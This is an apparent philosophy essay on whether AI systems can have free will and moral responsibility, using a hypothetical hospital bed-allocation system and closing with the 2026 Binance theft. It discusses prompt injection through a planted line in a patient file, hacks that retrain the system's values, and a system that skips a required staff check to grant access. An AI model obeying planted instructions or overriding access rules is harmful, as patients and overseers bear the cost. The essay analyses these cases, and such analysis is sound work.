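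A different worry applies especially to machines. List concedes that a person would lack free will if their psychological state always fixed their action. He doubts that this is true of people, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the variation in their behavior. But engineers could easily build a machine for which it is true. Suppose the hospital's system always gave the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would improve most. On the estimates given earlier, the system would always choose Ruth over Omar. Its estimates and goal would allow only one action, so it would have no options even on the coarse description.

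List reaches a similar conclusion about chess computers for a different reason. A simple chess program scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. We can explain its play by a fixed rule leading from each position to the next, and this works as well as saying that it wants to win and chooses its moves accordingly. Likewise, we can explain what a thermostat does without saying that it "believes" a room is too cold. List would ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as an agent that makes choices gives a clearly better explanation. By that standard, the survival formula has no free will. A system that reads doctors' notes, weighs considerations that nobody listed in advance and adjusts to unexpected facts might have it, if we could no longer feasibly explain what it does without referring to its beliefs and goals.

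This seems the weakest part of List's account. As he mentions in a footnote, one might object that the chess program's fixed rule still refers to its scoring of moves, so we haven't got rid of its goals. Another difficulty is that an engineer with better tools might explain the hospital's system without mentioning beliefs, and it would be odd if her new tools took away its free will. List can answer that explanations are only evidence, so the engineer would have discovered that the system never had free will. But then it's hard to be confident about any complicated machine until we know how well the alternatives could explain it.

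### Control without alternatives

Many people share List's view that responsibility requires an ability to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) observes that we seem to appeal to this principle whenever we say "I had no choice". In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false. He imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to do it by threats, hypnosis or tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he seems as responsible for it as he would have been if Black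 had not been there.

In the hospital version of the example, a technician wants Ruth to have the bed and installs a hidden program that would change the decision if the system were about to choose Omar. The system compares the files and chooses Ruth, so the hidden program does nothing. If the system would have been responsible for this choice without the program, it is hard to see how an unused program could excuse it.

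Critics reply that Jones had some alternative after all, because he could have shown the twitch that would have made Black step in. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) asks us to start with an agent who has no alternatives and to assume that he is therefore not responsible. It is very implausible that adding the mere possibility of an involuntary blush would make him responsible. Fischer admits that this argument isn't decisive, and doubts that anyone could provide one that is.

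List's account gives a less obvious answer. With the hidden program in place, Omar doesn't get the bed in any possible history, so the system seems to have no other option. But in a note to his earlier paper, List suggests separating the agent's own state from the state of its surroundings in Frankfurt's examples. The hidden program is part of the surroundings, so the system's own state could still have left both choices open. If that is enough for alternative possibilities, List and Frankfurt can agree about the hospital case.

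Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates two kinds of control with a car. A driver turns right, and the car responds normally. Without his knowledge, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He has guidance control because he guides the car to the right, but he lacks regulative control, which would require the power to make the car go somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control. On their account, an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive. By "mechanism" they mean roughly the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation.

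We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by keeping it fixed and asking what it would do in other circumstances. Jones acted from ordinary deliberation, so we ask what that deliberation would have led him to do given good reason to act differently. We ignore what Black would have done, because his intervention would have been a different mechanism. For the same reason, we also ignore the hidden program when we ask how the hospital's system responds to reasons.

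### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain what Fischer and Ravizza mean by moderate reasons-responsiveness. It has two parts, recognising reasons and acting on them, and the standard for recognising them is higher.

A mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if, in some possible situations where it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If she would not recognise a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason, and could not explain this in a way that made sense, then her way of deciding is too strange for her to be responsible for the purchase.

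A mechanism is weakly reactive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation where it operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. One situation is enough because Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Many critics have rejected this. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years, but who would run outside if his house were on fire. Because he would react to the fire, Fred is weakly reactive, so on this account he is responsible for staying at home on an ordinary day. Fischer is willing to strengthen the condition so that people like Fred no longer satisfy it.

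Mele's criticism seems even stronger for machines. Developers could train a system to move a bed from one patient to another whenever the survival figures change, but never to reverse a decision for any other reason. The system would be able to act on only one kind of reason.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no obstacle in principle to a machine that both recognises and acts on moral reasons. They point out that people recognise something like need without a special detector for it. We notice that a swimmer needs help because she is shouting and waving her arms, and a machine can register those things too. Whether it also understands why they matter is a separate question, which is part of the control condition because that condition includes receptivity to moral reasons.

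Todd and Tognazzini think that an agent could satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can see that the pain a slap would cause Jessica or Brian is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, he can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you. He recognises plenty of other reasons and sometimes acts on them, so the mechanism that produces his action seems to be moderately reasons-responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise.

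Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition makes no sense, so his mechanism isn't regularly receptive. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can see why he shouldn't. They could also say that anyone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible, but then they imagine that Tony is blind to pain in general and has no other reason to hold back. They prefer to add a requirement that the mechanism be receptive to the actual reason, meaning that in some possible situation the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it.

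Gaps like Tony's are very odd in a person but could easily occur in software. Suppose Omar gave up a bed last week because a doctor promised him the next one, and that this promise was a sufficient reason to choose him over Ruth. The hospital's system has processed the note about the promise. It responds sensibly to all kinds of medical facts, but nothing could make it treat a promise as a reason. On Fischer and Ravizza's original account, the system could still have guidance control when it gives Ruth the bed. With the extra requirement, it would lack that control in this case but keep it in cases that depend on medical facts. This seems the better result, since otherwise we would have to hold the system responsible for missing a reason it couldn't recognize, or exempt it from responsibility for everything.

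### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Guidance control requires that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and also be the agent's own. If a neurosurgeon secretly stimulated someone's brain so that they responded to reasons very well, Fischer would say the resulting actions did not come from the person's own mechanism. He and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it. This mostly happens gradually, as part of a moral education in which a child comes to have certain beliefs about herself.

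The account has three conditions, which Fischer quotes from his book with Ravizza. The agent must see itself as the source of its behaviour, in the sense that its choices have effects in the world. It must accept that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude for how it acts. And it must base this view of itself appropriately on the evidence.

A language model could easily print "I accept responsibility for this decision", but Fischer says that the agent must actually have the relevant beliefs. The hospital's system would come closer if it kept track of which beds it had assigned, learned what happened to the patients, and changed its later decisions in response, because it would then have evidence that its choices have effects. It would also have to recognise the choices as its own, which requires the first-person thought that Marta lacked when her neighbour shouted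 about her. If machines can have such thoughts, the first condition does not seem to exclude them.

The requirement to accept blame is more problematic. Mele describes a man called Phil who, under the influence of the philosopher Ted Honderich, stops seeing himself as a fair target of resentment or gratitude. Phil seems to be a responsible adult in every other respect, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account he is not responsible. Developers could exploit this requirement by training a system to believe that nobody can fairly blame a machine, since holding that belief would help to exempt the system from responsibility.

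Fischer says he would consider dropping the requirement in response to Phil's case. The agent would then need only to see, based on the evidence, that its choices have effects. He admits that this would no longer capture what people ordinarily mean by taking responsibility. A machine could also own its mechanism much more easily, since it would not need a view about whether it deserves resentment.

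Battaglia, in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, reads the account as setting two conditions, ownership and responsiveness, that persons can meet but autonomous systems can't properly satisfy. This may be true of ownership if machines can't have first-person beliefs. It is harder to defend for responsiveness, which depends on what a mechanism would do and so can be tested by experiment. Ownership also depends on how the mechanism came about, so a hack or a particular kind of training might undermine it.

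### A test with altered patient files

We can often only guess what a person's same process of deliberation would have produced if the reasons had been different, but an engineer can restore a software system with the same settings, change one fact and run it again. Suppose researchers collect 300 past decisions in which the hospital's system chose between two patients. In 100 of them, they edit one patient's file to give sufficient reason to choose the other patient, for example by adding a doctor's note that the patient who got the bed can recover safely on an ordinary ward. In another 100, they change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the files or the patient's room number. They rerun the last 100 unedited, because a system that uses randomness may change its decision anyway.

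The table gives invented results for four versions of the system. Each figure is the number of decisions, out of 100, that changed.

| Version of the system | Relevant edit | Irrelevant edit | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 92 | 4 | 3 |
| Erratic | 48 | 46 | 47 |
| Rigid | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Blind to promises | 80 | 4 | 3 |

The two kinds of edit correspond closely to List's two counterfactuals. A relevant edit should remove the system's judgment that the original patient has the stronger claim, and the responsive version then nearly always changes its decision. An irrelevant edit should change the circumstances but leave that judgment in place, and the decision then nearly always stays the same. This is good evidence that the judgment makes the difference. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the result suggests that the mechanism is receptive to reasons in an understandable pattern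 and acts on them.

The erratic version does badly on both accounts. Its decision changes about half the time whatever the researchers do to the files, as if it were tossing a coin. No judgment about the patients explains its choice, and it doesn't respond to reasons in any sensible pattern.

How we should judge the rigid version depends on why its decisions rarely change. The researchers could make it record which patient has the stronger claim before it decides. If the record hardly ever changes after a relevant edit, the system probably isn't recognising the new reasons, so it isn't regularly receptive. If the record changes 95 times and the decision only 5 times, the system seems to recognise the reasons without acting on them. It might still be weakly reactive, because Fischer and Ravizza require only one situation in which it acts for a sufficient reason. But the five changes are poor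 evidence that it ever does, since three decisions changed when nobody had edited anything. On List's account, the judgment about who has the stronger claim clearly isn't making the difference. Another state might be, such as a goal of never departing from past decisions.

The last version misses 20 of the relevant edits. Suppose all 20 concern a promise. The system's pattern is understandable, so Fischer and Ravizza would probably say it has guidance control over all its decisions. Todd and Tognazzini would deny that it has such control over decisions where a promise was the only sufficient reason to choose differently. List could say that the system has causal control even there, because its judgment about medical need still determines who gets the bed. He would have to attribute any lack of responsibility to his separate requirement that a responsible agent be able to make moral judgments.

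Even the responsive version might not be a responsible agent. A chess program would do well on a similar test, because it changes its move when someone moves the enemy queen but not when someone repaints the board. The survival formula would also do well if the edits changed the figures it used. The results show how decisions depend on reasons, but List would still ask whether the system is best explained as an agent, and Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the mechanism is its own.

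### Sampling and choosing

Most current language models choose their words partly at random, which might suggest that they don't really choose anything. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that when the hospital's system names a patient, it gives "Ruth" a probability of 0.7 and "Omar" 0.3. If we ran it ten times with the same files and the same text before the name, Omar would get the bed about three times.

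Engineers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. If a token's score is z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of Ruth are 7 to 3. Lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds to 49 to 9, which raises the probability that the system names Ruth to about 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1.

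Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible. He says responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments it can stand by, revise or disown. To have commitments, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and Keshet follows Searle in holding that a computer's states have meaning only for the people who interpret them. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet takes these two capacities together to be the free will that matters for responsibility. He argues that language models lack both, since they learn statistical patterns in text and select tokens from a probability distribution, and that random selection makes a model's output unpredictable without making the model its author.

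Keshet extends the argument to models that write a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Such a model may produce several lines of argument and pick the most common conclusion, but he thinks this is still statistical selection, and that the model doesn't understand the arguments as competing reasons or endorse one of them.

List's framework suggests a good reply. He can agree that drawing a token isn't choosing, just as a neuron's firing isn't. But a system that draws tokens may still make choices, because accurately describing its low-level process doesn't rule out accurately describing it as an agent too. Keshet answers that treating a model as if it had beliefs may be useful but doesn't give it any. List would say that the usefulness is evidence that the model has them.

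A version of Keshet's objection about randomness also applies to List's account of people. If two actions are possible given a person's psychological state, the one they perform might seem to be a fluke. List replies by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what the agent endorses or has reason to do. Martin Luther reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to withdraw his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by betraying his values. Luther's choice was not a fluke, because he endorsed one option and rejected the other.

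For the hospital's system, we should ask what produced the probability of 0.7. Suppose it drops to 0.05 when Ruth no longer needs the bed but stays at 0.7 when only her room number changes. The probability then depends on the reasons, even though a random draw follows. But Keshet is right about some individual decisions. If the system's weighing gave Ruth a probability of 0.97 and the draw picked Omar, the weighing would not explain why he got the bed. If the weighing left the two patients level, the draw alone would decide. The more firmly the weighing favours the patient who gets the bed, the less the random step matters. At a temperature close to zero it makes practically no difference, so the case against responsibility can't rest on sampling alone.

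Keshet says his argument is compatible with the view that free will consists in responding to reasons. He says language models fail this standard too, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But a mechanism that learned from statistics could still pass, because Fischer and Ravizza define responsiveness by what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different. Keshet's better point is that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could test this by showing the model both answers and checking whether it revises one, and whether the revision affects its later decisions.

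His requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own is harder to meet within List's framework. It resembles Fischer and Ravizza's condition of ownership, and none of List's three conditions for free will includes it. List says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. List can explain how a system that samples its words might also choose who gets a bed, but he would need a further argument to show that the system could regard the choice as its own.

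## How a hack can excuse a machine

Suppose the hospital's system is a responsible agent. It understands what matters morally, knows what it is doing and normally has guidance control over its decisions. One night an intruder with a grudge against Ruth breaks into the hospital's computers. The system would otherwise have given her the last bed, but Omar gets it and Ruth dies. Her family blames the system, and someone replies that the system wasn't at fault, because somebody had hacked it.

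Whether this is a good defence depends on what the intruder did. The table lists five possibilities.

| What the intruder does | Does the system act? | What is missing | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the order under the system's name | No | Any action by the system | Full |
| Falsifies the patient files | Yes | Knowledge | Full, unless the system should have noticed |
| Plants instructions in a text the system reads | Yes, unless the text replaces its deliberation | Knowledge or control | Full or partial |
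| Alters its internal processing for one decision | Not if the alteration settles the decision | Control | Full or partial |
| Retrains its values | Yes | Perhaps nothing at the time of the decision | Disputed |

### Forged orders and false files

If the intruder sends the order, the family is blaming the wrong party, much as a bank would be if it blamed a customer for a forged cheque. Strictly speaking, the system doesn't need an excuse, because it didn't send the order. The same is true if the intruder runs a second copy of the system elsewhere and has it write the order. Even if the two were trained identically, the original is no more responsible for what the copy does than a man is for what his identical twin does.

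The hack excuses the system only for the order. An hour later, the system might see in the register that Omar has a bed it never gave him. If it tells nobody while there is still time to save Ruth, it is responsible for that omission.

In the second variant, the intruder edits Ruth's file so that the bed seems to make no difference to her chances, and the system gives the bed to Omar. The control condition holds, because the system's deliberation ran normally and would have favoured Ruth if her file had been accurate. The epistemic condition fails, so the system has the same excuse it would have if a laboratory had accidentally swapped the blood samples.

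The system is still answerable for choosing Omar, and it has a good justification because, on the evidence it had, he needed the bed more. A doctor could defend herself in the same way if she prescribed penicillin to a patient who had hidden an allergy.

The excuse is weaker if there were warning signs. Suppose the system also received readings from the bedside monitors, and they showed Ruth's oxygen level falling while her file described her as breathing comfortably. A careful system would have asked a nurse to look at her. The intruder deceived this system, but the system was partly at fault, like the man who ignored the warning sign above the treadmill button.

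### Instructions planted in a document

A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such sentences "prompt injection." Suppose the intruder adds a line to a letter in Omar's file telling the system to give Omar the next free bed, and the system does so.

The line might deceive the system. If the system believes the line comes from the hospital's medical director, who has the authority to reserve beds, then it acts but lacks knowledge. A nurse who followed a forged note from the director would have the same excuse. The excuse would be poor if the note contained a request that no director would make.

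Alternatively, the line might stop the system from weighing the patients at all. The system would then obey whoever wrote the line, however much this harmed Ruth, rather like someone acting under the post-hypnotic suggestion that Strawson mentions. Because the line would have replaced the system's own deliberation, the control condition would fail and the system would be fully excused.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by rerunning the decision, as in the test with altered patient files. They would leave the planted line in place but make obeying it more harmful, for instance by adding a note that Ruth will die within the hour without the bed. If the system disobeys in 90 of 100 reruns, its deliberation still works when the line is present. If it obeys every time, they could change the signature on the line to a stranger's. If the system still obeys, its obedience doesn't depend on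 trust in the director, and it probably isn't weighing anything.

An influence that an agent can easily resist is a poor excuse. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has committed to not eating snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl an urge to snack about once a day. Carl can always resist, but he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from a subliminal message or arose normally.

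A system that nearly always resists planted instructions looks a lot like Carl. But if its occasional lapses come only from randomness in how it chooses its words, it has a better excuse than Carl, who could have tried harder.

### A single altered decision

In the fourth variant, the intruder leaves the documents alone and interferes with the system's internal activity while it is deciding. If the interference fixes the result whatever the files contain, it is an override, and the system has a full excuse. The order comes from the hospital's computer, but the system didn't decide on it any more than a sleepwalker decides to open the front door. Fischer's view of secret brain stimulation supports this conclusion, since the action doesn't come from the agent's own mechanism.

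The system would have this excuse even if it had been about to choose Omar anyway. In Frankfurt's example, Jones is responsible because Black never intervenes. Here the intruder did intervene, so the decision was not the system's own.

Smaller interference is harder to judge. Suppose the system scores each patient by how much the bed would reduce their chance of dying, and gives Ruth 60 points and Omar 40. If the intruder adds 30 points to Omar's score, Omar gets the bed. If the intruder adds only 5, Ruth still gets it. Five extra points would change the decision only if the patients were already within 5 points of each other. In that case the system would have had almost equally good reasons for either choice, so although such a small change is a weak excuse, it rarely leads to a serious wrong.

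De Marco quotes the philosopher Michael McKenna, who compares very slight manipulation to a lapse of attention caused by bad digestion and finds it hard to see why either would impair anyone's freedom. De Marco suggests that between slight and drastic changes, responsibility may decrease by degrees, depending on how severe the change is and how far it reduces the agent's ability to resist. By that standard, the 30 extra points might excuse one system more than another. A system that can compare its scores with the files before issuing an order could have caught the error, so it would keep some responsibility if it skipped the check. A system that noticed the interference and went ahead anyway would have even less of an excuse. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can notice such interference.

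### Chuck, Sally and the retrained system

In the last variant, the intruder changes what the system cares about. Until that night, it gave no weight to patients' criminal records. The intruder retrains it to regard people with criminal records as much less worth saving, and Ruth served a short prison sentence twenty years ago. The next morning the system reads her file, correctly estimates that she will probably die without the bed, and gives it to Omar because of her record. On the face of it, the system meets the epistemic condition, because it knows what it is doing. It also seems to meet the control condition, because it still sees Ruth's need as a reason to help her and would have given her the bed if Omar had been only slightly ill.

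*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes a well-known pair of examples from Mele that have the same structure. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it, so he freely set out to get rid of those reservations and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man called Don.

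Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character kept her from even wanting to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks about it, finds that the desire fits perfectly with her values, makes a plan, and kills him that afternoon.

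Chuck and Sally have similar values and similar abilities to respond to reasons when they kill, but many people judge that only Chuck is responsible. If they are right, responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls theories of responsibility internalist if they are based only on an agent's internal features, and externalist if they also include how the agent came to have those features.

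Frankfurt is an internalist. He thinks that if someone wholeheartedly identifies with a desire and acts on it, how he came to be that way makes no difference. On this view the retrained system has no excuse, and neither does Sally. A review of Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could avoid this result by saying that Sally does not really identify with her new desire. That is fairly plausible for someone who remembers a lifetime of kindness, but less so for a system that keeps no memory of its earlier decisions and has nothing that conflicts with its new values.

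Mele concludes that an agent is not directly responsible for an action if four things are all true. Direct responsibility is responsibility that doesn't derive entirely from responsibility for something else. In simpler words than Mele's, the four clauses are:

1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. The agent was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
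3. Very recently, bypassing suddenly and radically transformed the agent's values and made the action attractive. The agent did not consent to the bypassing and is not responsible for it.
4. Because of this, either the agent can do otherwise only thanks to other new values, which are radically unlike the old ones, or the agent has at least a "Luther-style" inability to do otherwise.

Bypassing means changing an agent's attitudes without engaging its capacity to assess and revise them. Sally satisfies all four clauses, so she isn't directly responsible for killing George. Chuck doesn't satisfy them all, because he has had his values for a long time and worked to acquire them.

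Clause 1 requires the system to have been in service for years, and the hospital's system may not have been. But the length of time presumably matters because it shows that the agent's values were settled, and engineers could look for other evidence of this in the system's past decisions. Clause 3 fits an overnight retraining well, but it would not fit an intruder who persuaded the system over a month of arguments about crime and punishment, because the arguments would have engaged the system's judgment.

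Whether clause 4 is true depends on how thoroughly the intruder changed the system's values. Dennett thought that when Luther said he could do no other, Luther meant that he saw the situation too clearly to act differently, though his rational control was unimpaired. The system is in a similar position if all its new values favour Omar. But suppose the intruder left the system's old concern for pain intact, and this concern could still have led it to choose Ruth. De Marco points out that clause 4 is false in cases of this kind, so the condition no longer excuses the system. An incomplete retraining therefore gives the system a worse excuse than a thorough one, because the surviving value gives it a way to resist.

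### Values the system never chose

Clause 2 may not hold for a machine. Mele assumes that Sally was responsible, to a significant extent, for her good character. The hospital's system got its original values from its developers' training and may have had no say in them. If it wasn't responsible for those values, clause 2 is false and Mele's condition doesn't excuse it. The system could still be excused on another ground, because the condition describes only one way of lacking responsibility.

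One could drop the clause. According to a note in De Marco's paper, Mele thinks the rest of the condition would still be enough to show that an agent isn't responsible, and this seems right. Imagine a nine-year-old whose parents have brought her up to be gentle and who deserves little credit for it. If the psychologists gave her Chuck's values overnight, she would have at least as good an excuse as Sally. It would be strange if having less control over her earlier character made her more responsible for what she did afterwards.

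Dropping the clause makes it harder to say why Sally has an excuse. In a review of *Manipulated Agents*, Hartman complains that Mele explains her innocence with a list of facts, including her responsibility for her former character, but doesn't say what unites them. Hartman thinks a unifying explanation would help with cases where Sally's former character was less good or she was less responsible for it. He also points out that Mele's condition applies only to radical reversals.

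A better explanation might be that Sally has had no chance to do anything about her new values. De Marco says that even after a radical reversal, an agent can become responsible for acting on its new attitudes once it has had an opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or integrate them with its other values. If Sally is excused because she lacked that opportunity, the hospital's system can be excused for the same reason, no matter who was responsible for its old values.

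On this account, the excuse can weaken over time. The system has a full excuse on the morning after the break-in, but a much weaker one after six months of weekly reviews in which it sees former prisoners die and could question its own ranking. A hack that rewrites a system for months is hard to classify as either an excuse or an exemption, but this account allows it to begin as a full excuse and gradually stop being one, provided the system can reconsider its values. If the system could never do so, the intruder had no such capacity to bypass, and it is doubtful that the system was ever a responsible agent.

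*On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) suggests another way to do without clause 2, which is to require that a responsible agent's history be free of events that defeat responsibility, such as severe manipulation. The retrained system fails this test because of what the intruder did, regardless of where its old values came from. The paper also argues that Mele's requirement for mature agents needs a companion theory for agents who are just starting out, such as toddlers, and that this theory should not depend on their history. Mele has since discussed how an ordinary child first becomes responsible. A newly trained system seems to need the same kind of explanation, because it has no earlier choices of its own to be responsible for.

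The hospital would probably respond to the break-in by reinstalling the previous version of the system. Hartman describes a version of Sally's story with a similar ending, in which the neuroscientists restore her old values at the end of the day. Blaming the restored system for Ruth's death seems as wrong as blaming the restored Sally for George's. Perhaps the retrained system was a different agent that ran on the same computers. If so, the original system is excused because someone else acted, as when the intruder forges the order, and the origin of its values doesn't matter. But the retrained agent would have had no old values to lose, so it would need a different excuse. It seems less plausible that Sally became a different agent, because her memories connect her to the woman who went to bed.

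Any explanation must avoid excusing too much. The system's original training also gave it values it had no chance to assess beforehand. If that alone excused the system, it would be excused for every decision it had ever made.

### Whether malice matters

An engineer's faulty update or a failing memory chip could change the system's values in the same way as the intruder, without anyone meaning harm. Philosophers who think Sally isn't responsible disagree about whether she would still have an excuse if nobody had manipulated her.

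On bypassing views, such as Mele's, Sally is excused partly because her new attitudes did not come through her capacities for control over her own mind. It doesn't matter whether a person or a natural event caused the change. On manipulator-focused views, she is excused because she was subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr test both kinds of view with the case of Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values while she slept. Many people think that Natalie, too, isn't responsible for killing her neighbour. Bypassing views easily explain why she wouldn't be, but manipulator-focused views generally can't, and their defenders are often happy to say that she is responsible.

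The philosopher Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views with an example called "machine induction", which De Marco discusses at length. A man called Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The random signals shape his character, his values and the way he thinks in particular situations. By chance, he ends up thinking like an ordinary person and responds to reasons as well as anyone. Under the signals' influence, he plans and carries out the murder of a man called White.

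Liu sees no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose character also results from causes that nobody controls. Liu therefore thinks that Plum is responsible, and presents bypassing theorists with a dilemma:

- If they say that Plum isn't responsible, they must say the same about everyone in a deterministic world.
- If they say that he is responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals, which is the conclusion they wanted to avoid.

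De Marco replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. If they reverse Plum's values in a single burst, as the psychologists did with Sally's, a bypassing theorist can excuse Plum without excusing everybody, because ordinary people don't undergo this even if determinism is true. If the signals only prompt certain thoughts, as a friend's provoking remark might, Plum is responsible for the murder, and he would be just as responsible if a person had sent the signals. De Marco thinks this conclusion is easy enough to accept.

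The same distinction applies to the hospital case. A chip failure that reverses the system's values excuses it, but a stray fluctuation that shifts a score by half a point does not. The bypassing view seems more plausible here, because the system has the same priorities, and has had equally little chance to reconsider them, whether an enemy or a broken chip rewrote its values.

Gideon Yaffe's version of the manipulator-focused view emphasizes that a manipulator, unlike an accident, can intervene again if the victim starts to change. In his example, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, someone has kept a man in a dark room since childhood to make him too docile to oppose the monarch. Yaffe compares this prisoner with a man who suffers the same conditioning through bad luck. Nothing would stop the unlucky man if he began to think for himself, whereas the prisoner's captor would step in and correct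 him. For Yaffe, the prisoner is less free because the captor leaves fewer lives open to him.

An intruder could treat the hospital's system like this by staying in the network and retraining it whenever its old values began to return. But continued supervision can't fully explain why victims of manipulation lack responsibility. As De Marco and Cyr argue, Sally's case is just as compelling if the psychologists die immediately after changing her values. A bypassing theorist can still say that supervision makes the excuse last longer, because by undoing every attempt at recovery, the intruder deprives the system of the opportunity that would otherwise make it responsible again.

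Malice seems to matter most when each influence is mild. The intruder could send the system one slightly slanted document a day for a year, none of them hard to resist, until it ranks former prisoners last. De Marco considers a similar history for Plum and isn't sure how people would judge it. He notes that advertising already works on all of us in roughly this way. On a bypassing view, the system would probably be responsible for the result, because it had control at each step. Anyone who would accept that verdict if the slant had come from ordinary newspapers, but hesitates because someone planned it, has some sympathy with the manipulator-focused view.

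That view can also explain why an agent might lack responsibility if someone designed it from the beginning to perform a certain action. A bypassing view can't explain this, because the agent had no earlier capacities to bypass.

The intruder's motive affects how much we should blame the intruder, but the intruder's guilt doesn't by itself make the system less responsible. De Marco and Cyr point out that even a view focused on the manipulator needn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount that passes from the victim to the manipulator. Two burglars can both be fully responsible for the same burglary, and an intruder and a careless system can both be responsible for a death.

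### Letting the intruder in

Hartman relays Mele's example of two drunk drivers. Van gets himself drunk and drives home. Other people force alcohol down Ike's throat and put him in his car. Both are too drunk to realise they are impaired, and each kills a pedestrian without knowing it. Neither meets the conditions for responsibility while driving, yet Van seems responsible for the death he causes and Ike doesn't. Van's responsibility is indirect because it derives from his earlier free choice to drink. Philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing.

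Tracing can limit all five of the system's defences. Suppose the system decides who may use its maintenance account. A week before Ruth's death, it received a request for access from an unfamiliar address. The hospital's rules required it to confirm such requests with a member of staff, but it granted access without checking, to save time. The intruder then used the account to override its decision about the bed. The system had no control over the resulting decision, so it isn't directly responsible for it. But it did control the decision to grant access, and it knew why the rule existed, so it may be indirectly responsible. Mele's condition also allows for this, since clause 3 applies only to bypassing for which the agent isn't responsible.

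The system could foresee that a stranger with access might harm patients, and that is enough to blame it, even though it couldn't have foreseen that Ruth in particular would die. Van is to blame for the same reason, since he could foresee the danger without knowing which pedestrian he would hit. Still, carelessness about a password is a lesser wrong than deliberately leaving someone to die, so the family should blame the system for carelessness and only the intruder for killing Ruth.

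Tracing works only if the system met the conditions for responsibility at the earlier time. The system is in Ike's position if its developers gave it no way to check who was asking, if they never taught it that strangers might lie to get access, or if the intruder had already tampered with its judgment when it approved the request. The investigation would then have to turn to whoever designed the access system.

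### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used a company's own AI tool while stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's report on the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a malicious version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, fake recruiters persuaded a second engineer to download a job "assignment" that contained malware.

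On 20 October, the attackers used this second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the computers of two more employees, including the engineer from June. Nine days later, they used one of those computers, with credentials stolen from the other, to run the script that launched the theft.

Early coverage emphasized the AI tool's role in the hack. The Reuters story *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) opened by saying that the hackers had used a compromised computer and the AI tool to gain control of the company's wallets. Constantin (2026) likewise wrote in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers had used the tool to take control of the wallets. A fuller Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026),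 left the tool out of its opening and described its use as one of several steps.

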